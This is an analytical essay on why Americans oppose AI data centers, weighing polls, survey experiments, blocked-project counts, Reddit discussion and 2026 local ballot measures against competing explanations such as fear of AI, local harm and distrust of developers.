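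People also have little reason to hide a dislike of AI from a pollster. A resident who fears AI might talk about noise at a county hearing because local officials have rules about noise, but there is no such advantage to doing so in a web survey. The answers people gave Gallup are therefore probably honest, even if they don't fully understand what shaped their views.

In the University of Virginia survey, adults who opposed local data centers or had no opinion said how much money it would take to win their support. The median acceptable payment was $10,000, according to the National Security Institute, although some people refused any amount. The payment was hypothetical, which makes it easier to name a price, and the people with no opinion probably lowered the median. But many respondents said they would accept money, which would be surprising if they wanted to stop AI for the sake of humanity.

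## Experiments and comparisons with other facilities

An ordinary poll can show that people who dislike AI tend to oppose data centers, but those people may differ from everyone else in other ways, such as trusting companies less or living where electricity is expensive. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each respondent reads.

Suppose a pollster asks 200 people about an AI data center near their home and another 200 about a warehouse of the same size. Because chance assigned them, the two groups should contain similar shares of renters, Republicans and people who can't stand large companies. If 60% oppose the data center and 40% oppose the warehouse, the margin of error on the gap is

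1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 points. A 20-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and the difference in what people read must have caused it. But the pollster still wouldn't know which part of the description mattered. A data center differs from a warehouse in its link to AI, its electricity use and the number of people it employs, and any of these could be responsible.

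### Warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. The institute randomly assigned 809 American adults to a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, and asked how they would feel about having that facility within 10 miles of their home. Like data centers, warehouses are associated with Big Tech, because of Amazon, but they use fewer resources and bring more permanent jobs. Nuclear plants are an obvious hazard without a link to big business, and landfills take up space but are clearly necessary.

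People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they preferred a nuclear plant to a data center. The ranking doesn't show how large the gaps were, and with about 200 people per facility, a lead of less than 10 points for the nuclear plant could easily be chance. In March, Gallup used parallel wording for the two facilities and found a much clearer gap, with 71% of adults opposing a data center in their area and 53% opposing a nuclear plant.

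The Virginia researchers also asked how much the facility would benefit respondents, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. Data centers ranked lowest for local benefits but nearly matched nuclear plants for national ones. They were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. People's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town or city.

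Jobs seem to be a large part of this. When people wrote down their thoughts, a third of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Among those considering a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those answers were skeptical. If the groups were of equal size, about 67 people mentioned jobs for the warehouse and 30 for the data center. The gap of about 18 points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but only about six answers were skeptical.

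Respondents also judged the company behind the facility, including whether it would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead. They rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse builders the least.

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes from these results that people who evaluate a proposed data center "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Maura Austin, one of the researchers, thinks people are "channeling" a wider resistance into data centers (quoted in Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

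That goes further than the results support. None of the four facilities was a data center with no connection to AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of a data center's other features. The complaint that a data center brings few jobs and little local benefit is about the facility itself, and people might react the same way to a fully automated warehouse.

The ratings of developers are good evidence for the distrust explanation, but it is hard to know what causes the distrust. Cole suggests that people see developers as opportunistic because they bring no local benefits. Distrust could also make people doubt the benefits, since someone who thinks a developer lies will not believe its promises of jobs. Respondents were randomly assigned a facility to consider, but their expectations of it and opinions of its builder were not randomized. The popularity of warehouses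 is evidence against a general hostility to Big Tech, as Masley had argued, though some respondents may not have thought of Amazon.

Given the 10-mile distance, respondents' objections probably had more to do with bills, water or the character of the area than with noise, unless they pictured the building much closer.

The institute has a point of view, but no obvious reason to blame AI. It treats public support as a resource the United States needs to lead in AI and warns that opposition will hinder that effort.

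An earlier survey by the same National Security Institute gives more direct evidence that AI plays some part. In June, the institute asked people how much residents' quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources had each influenced their view of a local data center. Close to 80% of opponents said all five had, so at least that many gave AI development some weight. In Gallup's open-ended answers, at most 39% of opponents mentioned anything that could have been about AI. People can easily agree that a listed factor mattered a little, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI is a main motive. But it suggests that many people who don't bring up AI themselves still give it some weight.

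### The Harvard and MIT survey

Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He designed the November 2025 Harvard and MIT survey of 1,000 Americans, in which supporters of a local data center outnumbered opponents.

The survey also covered three other types of facility. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, below e-commerce warehouses (0.61) and automobile factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical facilities (0.37). Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby."

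Ansolabehere used a statistical analysis of survey answers, not an experiment, to find which beliefs best predicted support. Respondents said how a large facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, long-term jobs, economic growth and the quality of life in their community. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. Only 8% of respondents, about 80 people, expected lower prices, so the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points.

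Ansolabehere next took the other four beliefs into account, which roughly means comparing people who agree about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life but disagree about prices. The link between beliefs about prices and support fell by about half. The Salata Institute reports that quality of life now mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* also ranks quality of life first, but reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices.

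This ranking is probably weak evidence about motives, because "quality of life" overlaps with nearly everything else. If higher bills make life in a town worse, then comparing only people who agree about quality of life hides part of the effect of bills. A person who opposes a data center because of AI may also say that it would make the community worse to live in. None of the five beliefs was about AI or trust in companies, so the analysis could not have identified either as a motive.

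The case for treating data centers as ordinary industrial projects therefore depends mostly on their middling score. That score was reasonable evidence in November 2025, but public opinion has changed a lot since then. The Virginia project began in June 2026, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose 12 points between the spring and summer of that year.

The two studies also differ in how people were questioned. Ansolabehere's respondents gave their views on all four facilities, while each person in Virginia's experiment considered only one. A data center can look fairly harmless beside a petrochemical plant. When asked, nearly two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents said a data center would create long-term jobs, but few of Virginia's respondents brought up jobs unprompted. Many people may expect a data center to create jobs without caring much about them.

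The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. In both studies, warehouses were the most popular facility, and people's support depended heavily on what they thought the facility would do to their community.

### Where data centers rank

In other surveys from 2026, data centers ranked at or near the bottom of the facilities compared. The Next Web's *Most Americans don't want an AI data centre next door* (2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 4,000 US residents that the property company Redfin commissioned in May. In August, Public First surveyed 2,007 adults for ITIF about 10 kinds of local development. This table shows the percentage of respondents who opposed each facility.

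| Survey | Date | Data center | More welcome | Less welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, in Axios | November 2025 | 32% | Warehouse, automobile factory | Petrochemical facility (52%) |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | Nuclear plant (53%) | – |
| Redfin, in The Next Web | May 2026 | 53% | Apartment block (39%), mixed-use development (32%) | – |
| Public First, in ITIF | August 2026 | 46% | All nine others, from housing (15%) to a power plant or electric infrastructure (33%) | None |
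| University of Virginia, in Cole | Published November 2026 | – | Warehouse, nuclear plant | Landfill |

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner reports that, in Heatmap's polling, Americans were more likely to support a coal power plant near them than an AI data center. A coal plant pollutes far more, so people can't be ranking these facilities by their actual environmental harm.

Respondents may rank data centers below other facilities for reasons other than their connection to AI. Someone worried about bills might prefer a power plant, which supplies electricity, to a data center, which uses it. Few people expect a company to propose a new coal plant near them, so it is easy not to worry about one. People ranking facilities by perceived harm could also put data centers last if they have heard a lot of bad news about them and little about coal.

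When Public First also asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it undeveloped and 33% preferred a data center. Many people evidently have reasons to object to data centers other than losing a better use for the land.

### Would people mind a data center for online banking?

A more direct test of the AI explanation keeps the building the same and changes what it is for. In the August survey, Public First asked whether people supported building more of several things in America:

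| Build more in America | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% |
| Offices for an American tech company's new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centers to train AI models | 31% | 33% |

Opposition was 9 points higher for AI training data centers than for banking and streaming ones, and support was 11 points lower. Some of the gap may also exist because people like banking and streaming services, since nearly everyone uses online banking or streams video. ITIF's announcement describes support for the banking data centers as a majority, but it was 42%, which is a plurality. Compared with data centers for government data, those for AI training had 7 points more opposition and 6 points less support.

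An AI laboratory's offices had less support than data centers for banking, even though offices need far less water and electricity. Concern about local harm doesn't easily explain this. Dislike of AI would explain it, but so might distrust of the "American tech company" in the question.

The effect of AI was much larger among people who planned to vote Democrat in the midterms than among Republican voters. Democratic voters' opposition rose from 27% for banking data centers to 41% for AI training. Among Republican voters it rose from 19% to 24%, and support still exceeded opposition by 22 points.

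Seb Wride of Public First concludes that the backlash reflects "growing concern about AI in general," as well as worries about water and energy. The survey supports a weaker version of this claim. But 46% of respondents opposed a new data center in their own community, whatever its use, compared with 33% who opposed building more AI-training centers in America. Putting a data center in people's own community therefore seems to add at least as much opposition as using it for AI. The comparison is rough because the two questions were in different parts of the survey.

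Change Research's April wording test, which used separate groups, found that mentioning AI had only a slight effect. ITIF does not mention separate groups for Public First's questions. If the same people saw all four items, seeing them together may have led people to distinguish more sharply between AI and banking. Public First also specified that the data centers would train AI, while Change Research mentioned AI only as one technology that data centers power.

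ITIF has a clear stake in the subject. Its president, Daniel Castro, calls data centers "essential infrastructure" and argues that the United States cannot lead in AI while opposing them. A finding that the public has turned against AI does little to help that cause, although it supports a call for someone to defend the technology.

### Safety rules and clean power

If people oppose data centers because they fear AI, rules that make AI safer should win some of them over. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters from June 10 and 11, 2026. When a data center came with no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep it out of their community and 21% would allow it. When it came with safety rules, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it.

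The institute calls this majority support, but 47% is less than half. It also states that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center alongside safety rules. Those numbers cannot come from the question that produced 47% overall. They probably come from another question, in which voters chose between a data center with rules and one without, and 74% chose the one with rules. Someone who wants no data center could easily give that answer.

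Tests of clean power had similar results. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports a survey of 5,428 people conducted for Climate Power from January 30 to February 3. Blue Rose asked respondents about an AI data center near their community that ran mainly on clean energy or mainly on fossil fuels. Global Strategy Group first asked voters about a data center in their community with no stated power source, then about one that used clean energy instead of fossil fuels. Net support in this table is the share who supported the data center minus the share who opposed it.

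| Test | Less attractive version | More attractive version | Change in net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | No AI-specific rules: −36 | AI safety rules: +9 | 45 points |
| Blue Rose Research | Fossil fuels: −16 | Clean energy: +25 | 41 points |
| Global Strategy Group | No stated source: −9 | Clean energy: +31 | 40 points |

Safety rules and clean power probably both raise support because many people welcome almost any assurance that someone has taken precautions. If the effect of safety rules proved that AI drives the opposition, the effect of clean power would also prove that pollution does. A poll could test this by offering a promise that addresses neither concern, such as attractive landscaping. If that also raised net support by 40 points, we could learn little about motives from any of these tests.

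Another problem is that the polls don't appear to have shown each version of the question to a separate group. Global Strategy Group describes voters who oppose data centers in general but support clean-powered ones, so the same people must have answered both questions. Neither the AI Policy Institute nor Blue Rose Research mentions separate groups. People who see both versions can tell which one is supposed to be better, and may answer accordingly.

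Each sponsor also had an interest in the result. Climate campaign groups commissioned both clean-power tests. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it works on the implications of advanced AI, and its finding could help make the case for safety rules.

Clean power changed people's expectations about utility bills as well as pollution. In Global Strategy Group's survey, the share who thought a data center would have a positive effect or none on local utility bills rose from 35% to 53% when it ran on clean energy. The clean version also replaced an industry that voters distrusted with one they trusted. Trust in clean energy companies to look out for voters exceeded distrust by 18 points, while distrust exceeded trust by 31 points for oil and gas companies and 27 points for AI companies. The test therefore can't separate concern about the environment from concern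 about money or distrust.

Support in Blue Rose Research's survey varied widely with the question. Only 16% supported building AI data centers close to where people live, including near their own community. Yet 53% supported one near their community if it used clean energy, and 31% did even if it used fossil fuels. The 53% is still some evidence against the AI explanation, because it shows that, at least in early 2026, most people would accept a clean-energy facility even when the question called it an "AI data center."

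Mentioning costs can increase opposition. E&E News reports that opposition in one poll jumped to almost 60% when the question added a hypothetical $50 cost increase. This fits the local-harm explanation, though people tend to turn against most projects when a pollster attaches a price.

A conjoint experiment can separate these influences better. Researchers show people hypothetical data centers and randomly and independently vary features such as the power source, the owner and the effect on electricity prices, so they can estimate how much each one matters. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* used this method in Germany, along with short texts about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own technology. The texts increased support only marginally, but support varied substantially with the kind of data center. The German results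 may not apply to Americans, but an American version that included AI as a feature would be a much better test than any of the polls about safety rules or clean power.

### What it would cost to buy support

The National Security Institute has also studied what developers could offer. In one experiment, it randomly assigned people to four groups to compare different local investments, and measured their opinions before and after. Some people change their answers simply because they are asked twice, but that should happen equally in every group, so any difference between the groups comes from the investments.

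In the institute's June survey, non-supporters named a median payment of $10,000, as a one-time tax rebate for each local resident. The institute estimates that paying this to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

Non-supporters were about 83% of the sample, and roughly half of them said they would accept $10,000 or less. If people kept to their answers, a $10,000 rebate would raise support from about 17% to about 59%.

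The median rose with income, from $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 a year to $25,000 in the middle group and $50,000 in those earning over $150,000. People would normally price a nuisance this way, because $10,000 matters less to a richer household.

But 22% of non-supporters, or about 18% of everyone in the survey, would accept only payments above $1 million. Some of them may have wanted to express anger rather than name a serious price. Others may object to AI on principle, or love where they live too much to give up its peace and quiet for money. Their answers to a question about money don't show which of these reasons they had.

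## What people do: hearings, ballots and blocked projects

Most people whom pollsters count as opponents have taken no action beyond answering the poll. Far fewer speak at a hearing, start a petition or campaign for a ban, and those who do may differ from the rest. If most of these active opponents live near a proposed site, local harm could explain why projects fail even if it does not explain national opinion.

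### Who fills the room

Suppose a county has 50,000 opponents of data centers, and 8% of them, or 4,000, live near a proposed site. If 1 in 40 of these neighbors and 1 in 1,000 of the other opponents go to the hearing, 100 neighbors and 46 others will attend. Neighbors would then make up 68% of the opponents at the hearing, even though they are only 8% of the opponents in the county.

More generally, let s be the share of opponents who live nearby and r be how many times as likely they are as other opponents to attend. The neighbors' share of the room is

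s × r / (s × r + 1 − s).

When s is 8%, neighbors are a majority once r exceeds 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. An r that high is easy to believe when one person would see the building from the kitchen and another lives 20 miles away.

A national poll can't test this because it would include too few people who have been to a hearing. In the example, 146 of the 50,000 opponents attended, or about 0.3%. The Milltown Partners sample had roughly 2,300 opponents, so at that rate about seven of them, scattered across the country, would have been to a hearing.

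The better evidence comes from people who follow local disputes. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025, found that grassroots groups typically form around a single proposed project. Their members are generally local residents who mostly write letters and comment at government meetings. Larger organizations, such as local chapters of the Sierra Club, bring staff and money for lawsuits. This suggests neighbors start most of the disputes, though Data Center Watch did not survey the groups' members.

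Petitions are different because people can sign them in a minute from anywhere. A petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Tennessee's most populous county has only about 900,000 residents, including children, so most of the signers are very unlikely to live near the site.

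### Counting blocked projects

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That is roughly as much as in all of 2025.

Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It describes its work as objective and nonpartisan, but it also sells detailed reports on the political risks to data centers, and these reports are worth more to buyers if the risks look large.

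| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, to March 2025 | – | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

According to the first report, researchers went through local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They called a project blocked if the authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew because of local opposition, and delayed if its timetable had slipped but the developer was still seeking approval.

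These definitions are reasonable, but the totals can be misleading. A single Arizona proposal by the developer Tract accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects in the first report. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and three months later announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby location as a separate project, so the $14 billion stayed in the total. It also counted a $3 billion campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, as delayed even though the campus had won approval, because opponents might still fight the substation and power lines it needed.

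Opposition is also rarely the only cause of a delay, as Data Center Watch itself warns. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. The reasons included shortages of power and grid equipment as well as community opposition. A developer who can't get a grid connection may also give up more readily when residents object, and the cancellation would then look like a victory for the residents.

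*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a white paper by the consultancy Carbon Direct, covers 46 American AI data center projects that were blocked, withdrawn or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Data Center Watch counted 75 in three months. Such a large gap must come mostly from what each organization chose to include.

The number of groups has the same problem. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the longer-term growth probably reflects a wider search, since the first report examined only 28 states. That report also included groups that fight power plants or transmission lines and could indirectly delay a data center. Each group counts once regardless of size, whether it is three neighbors with a Facebook page or a Sierra Club chapter.

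In the second quarter, the number of affected projects fell by 40% and their value by nearly half, and the number of groups barely grew. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose by 12 points between spring and summer. Perhaps developers had started to avoid hostile places, or had fewer proposals ready for a decision. Either way, the number of blocked projects is a poor measure of how many people oppose data centers.

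### What the organized opponents want

Data Center Watch concluded in its first report that opposition was "largely motivated by local concerns," such as bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Miquel Vila, its lead analyst, has since said that opponents who live far from a site are really objecting to AI. He may be right that a new kind of opponent has joined, because the first report covered a period when few people far from a site had an opinion. But Data Center Watch describes the statewide and national organizations that were joining the opposition in early 2026 as focused on energy, water, land use and electricity bills, so even the organized opponents without a site nearby were mostly not campaigning against AI.

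Carbon Direct's review gives more support to the distrust explanation. In the cases it highlights, the public record showed that process and transparency were among the top three concerns. The review also found that benefits packages offered late in a dispute consistently failed, and its explanation, that residents saw them as concessions rather than commitments, is plausible. However, the review covers only projects that ran into trouble. If developers were just as secretive about the projects that went ahead, secrecy would not explain why the others failed.

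### Moratoriums where nobody has proposed anything

Local governments have also adopted moratoriums on large data centers, often before any developer arrived. In spring 2026, CLOSUP, the University of Michigan center, asked Michigan's local officials about these moratoriums. CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium* reports that 39% said their jurisdiction had one and another 33% said it was considering one.

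Michigan has about 1,850 counties, townships, cities and villages. If the officials who answered are typical, the state had around 700 local moratoriums. Pew Research Center's list had only 1,556 planned data centers nationwide, so most of these places can't have had a listed project of their own.

| Type of Michigan jurisdiction | Has a moratorium | Is considering one |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 32% | 43% |
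| Mostly rural | 41% | 25% |
| Mostly urban | 55% | 12% |
| Urban | 74% | 18% |

Urban places were more than twice as likely as rural ones to have a moratorium, even though Michigan's officials reported stronger opposition in townships than in cities. Small governments may be slower to act, since many have no planning staff to draft an ordinance. Among jurisdictions with fewer than 1,500 residents, 19% had a moratorium, compared with 59% of those with more than 30,000. But townships were more likely than cities to either have a moratorium or be considering one, at 76% to 54%.

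*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives examples from other states. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, had no proposal but banned data centers through 2031 because its water supply was limited.

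These governments expected a developer to turn up and wanted rules first, which fits the local-harm explanation. None was next to a data center, and none was obviously protesting against AI. Their stated reasons deserve some caution, though, because a council has powers over land and water but not AI.

### Comments at public meetings

Ninety percent of public comments on data centers at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, according to a November 2026 analysis covered by TechRadar in *New report claims 'America hates data centers'* (Udinmwen, 2026). Water and power were the main concerns, and the backlash crossed party lines. TechRadar's tags link the analysis to Prophecy Gov and a website called American Sentiment.

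The 90% negative share is not far above what polling would predict. Annenberg's summer survey found 61% of adults opposed to local data centers and 14% in support. If everyone who took a side were equally likely to speak at a meeting, 61 / (61 + 14) = 81% of the comments would be negative. If opponents were twice as likely as supporters to speak, the share would be 122 / (122 + 14) = 90%. A factor of two is quite modest, since people with a complaint are usually more willing to give up an evening than people who are content.

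A count of comments doesn't show whether the commenters live near the site, or even in town. City of Monterey Park's *Agenda Item No 9A Written Communications* (2026) includes an email asking the California city's council for a citywide ban. The sender's only stated connection to the city was that they "frequent" it.

### What Reddit users discuss

Anyone can join an online discussion, so it should include more distant opponents. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, searched Reddit for posts about data centers. After removing irrelevant and very minor posts, they had 798 posts and 102,328 comments spanning more than a decade and ending in January 2026.

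They used a large language model, DeepSeek v3.1, to label each post as for, against or neither. Two engineers also labeled 300 of the posts by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two engineers had a kappa of 0.79 with each other, and the model averaged above 0.6 with them, which is decent for a task on which people disagree.

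The model labeled 246 posts (31%) as against data centers, 96 (12%) as in favor and 456 (57%) as neither. Posts against data centers drew 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favor. But the researchers did not label the comments separately, so some comments under those posts may have defended data centers.

A clustering program then sorted the posts against data centers by theme:

| Theme | Posts | Share |
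|---|---|---|
| Use of water, electricity and other resources | 104 | 43% |
| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 83 | 34% |
| Political opposition, including calls for a pause | 31 | 13% |
| Corporate and political accountability | 20 | 8% |
| Unassigned | 5 | 2% |

None of the themes is AI itself. Secrecy and accountability together account for 103 posts, almost exactly as many as resources, so distrust looks more important here than in most polls. But the secrecy cluster also contains many complaints about the power grid.

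The method was probably biased toward finding concerns about resources. One labeling rule was to mark any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, costs or health as against data centers, and no rule mentioned fear of AI. The program also sorted the model's explanations of its labels, not the original posts. An explanation written under those rules is likely to mention water and electricity even if the person who wrote the post cared more about something else. Another rule counted news of a rejected data center as opposition, although the person who posted it may have had no opinion.

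Koyama and colleagues could not tell how far users lived from a data center, and some posts concerned projects in Canada. But the five phrases with the highest engagement came from three national news stories: Senator Bernie Sanders calling for a pause, a planned Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and IBM's chief executive doubting that AI spending would pay off. Reddit users are also younger than the average American and choose what to post, so the study is better evidence of which arguments are circulating than of how many people accept them.

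### Monterey Park's ban

A ballot measure avoids part of this problem, because people who would never speak at a hearing can vote. In June 2026, Monterey Park, a city of about 62,000 people east of Los Angeles, held the country's first public vote to ban data centers.

The dispute began over a single site, a vacant 16-acre office complex. The investment firm HMC StratCap bought it in late 2024 for $39 million, according to Techstrong.it, and proposed a 218,400-square-foot data center with a substation and backup diesel generators. The firm promised a small park and millions of dollars a year in tax revenue. Governing gives the data center's size as 247,000 square feet and reports that the building would have been less than 500 feet from the nearest home.

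Residents formed a group called No Data Center Monterey Park. *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC, banning power-hungry data centers* (Hayes, 2026) reports that its co-founder, Steven Kung, argued the facility would have tripled local electricity use. The city presented the ban to voters as a way to protect air, drinking water and public health and to prevent higher electricity and water rates. The ban passed with 88% of the vote, 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

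Very few of those voters can have lived next to the site. Monterey Park covers a little under 8 square miles, so the area within half a mile of the site would hold roughly a tenth of its residents. Even if all of them had voted for the ban, most of its support must have come from farther away. Yet the whole city is within 5 miles of the site, and Pew defines living near a data center as living within that distance. Whether these voters count as neighbors or distant opponents therefore depends on the definition. The arguments made to them were mostly about effects that would reach well beyond the adjoining streets.

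The vote also came after HMC had withdrawn its application in April and the council had passed its own ban, according to Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban*. In practice, the measure meant that only another public vote could lift the ban. People who wanted that may not have trusted a future council to hold out against a developer, which would fit the distrust explanation, although the council itself put the question on the ballot.

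Neither the campaign's main arguments nor the ban itself was specific to AI. Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)* describes a definition based on storing and processing large amounts of data on a site of an acre or more, which would include a data center for online banking. But campaigners choose the arguments they expect to win with, and a voter who hated AI could vote yes without agreeing with any of those arguments.

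### The November measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centers. Opponents had also won all six local votes earlier in the year.

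The 40 results are not representative of American towns, because more than half came from Ohio and a question is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. They do show that, among people who voted in these places, opposition extended beyond a loud minority at hearings.

Several ballot measures fit the local-harm explanation better than the AI explanation. In Grove City, Ohio, voters decided that any development needs their approval if it would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of electricity or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. That rule would apply to a large enough warehouse but not to a small data center running AI. Perry, Ohio, voted to require financial guarantees from hyperscale developers in exchange for certain tax incentives, which makes sense for people who doubt a company's promises. Across the country, voters approved five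 complete bans and twelve partial ones, some of which apply only to large data centers.

However, voters could only answer the question on the ballot. Someone who wanted to stop AI altogether had good reason to vote for a partial ban if it was the only ban offered.

California's one complete ban in November was almost certainly in Alhambra. Gile (2026), in *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*, reported in July that the city would vote on an outright ban, and the side favoring limits lost only on Harwood's measure nationwide. Alhambra borders Monterey Park, so the idea of a ban may have spread from one city to the next.

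Journalists disagreed somewhat about what the November votes meant. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, saw anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, listed electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Vote totals can't settle this because ballots don't record voters' reasons.

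### Do data centers decide who wins office?

In small places, voters sometimes remove officials who support data centers. Data Center Watch's first report describes how voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, which the new board canceled the next month. Residents had worried about utility rates and the developer's credibility. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported an Amazon data center. One project can dominate a small local race, and a few hundred voters can change the result.

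Larger races are much harder to interpret. After critics of data centers did well in November 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind. Data Center Watch's September 2026 briefing found "limited evidence" that a position for or against data centers consistently determines who wins. The 2026 midterms probably did not make the question easier, because Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats, by Bonatesta's count two days after the election, and a swing that large makes it hard to isolate the effect of a candidate's position on data centers.
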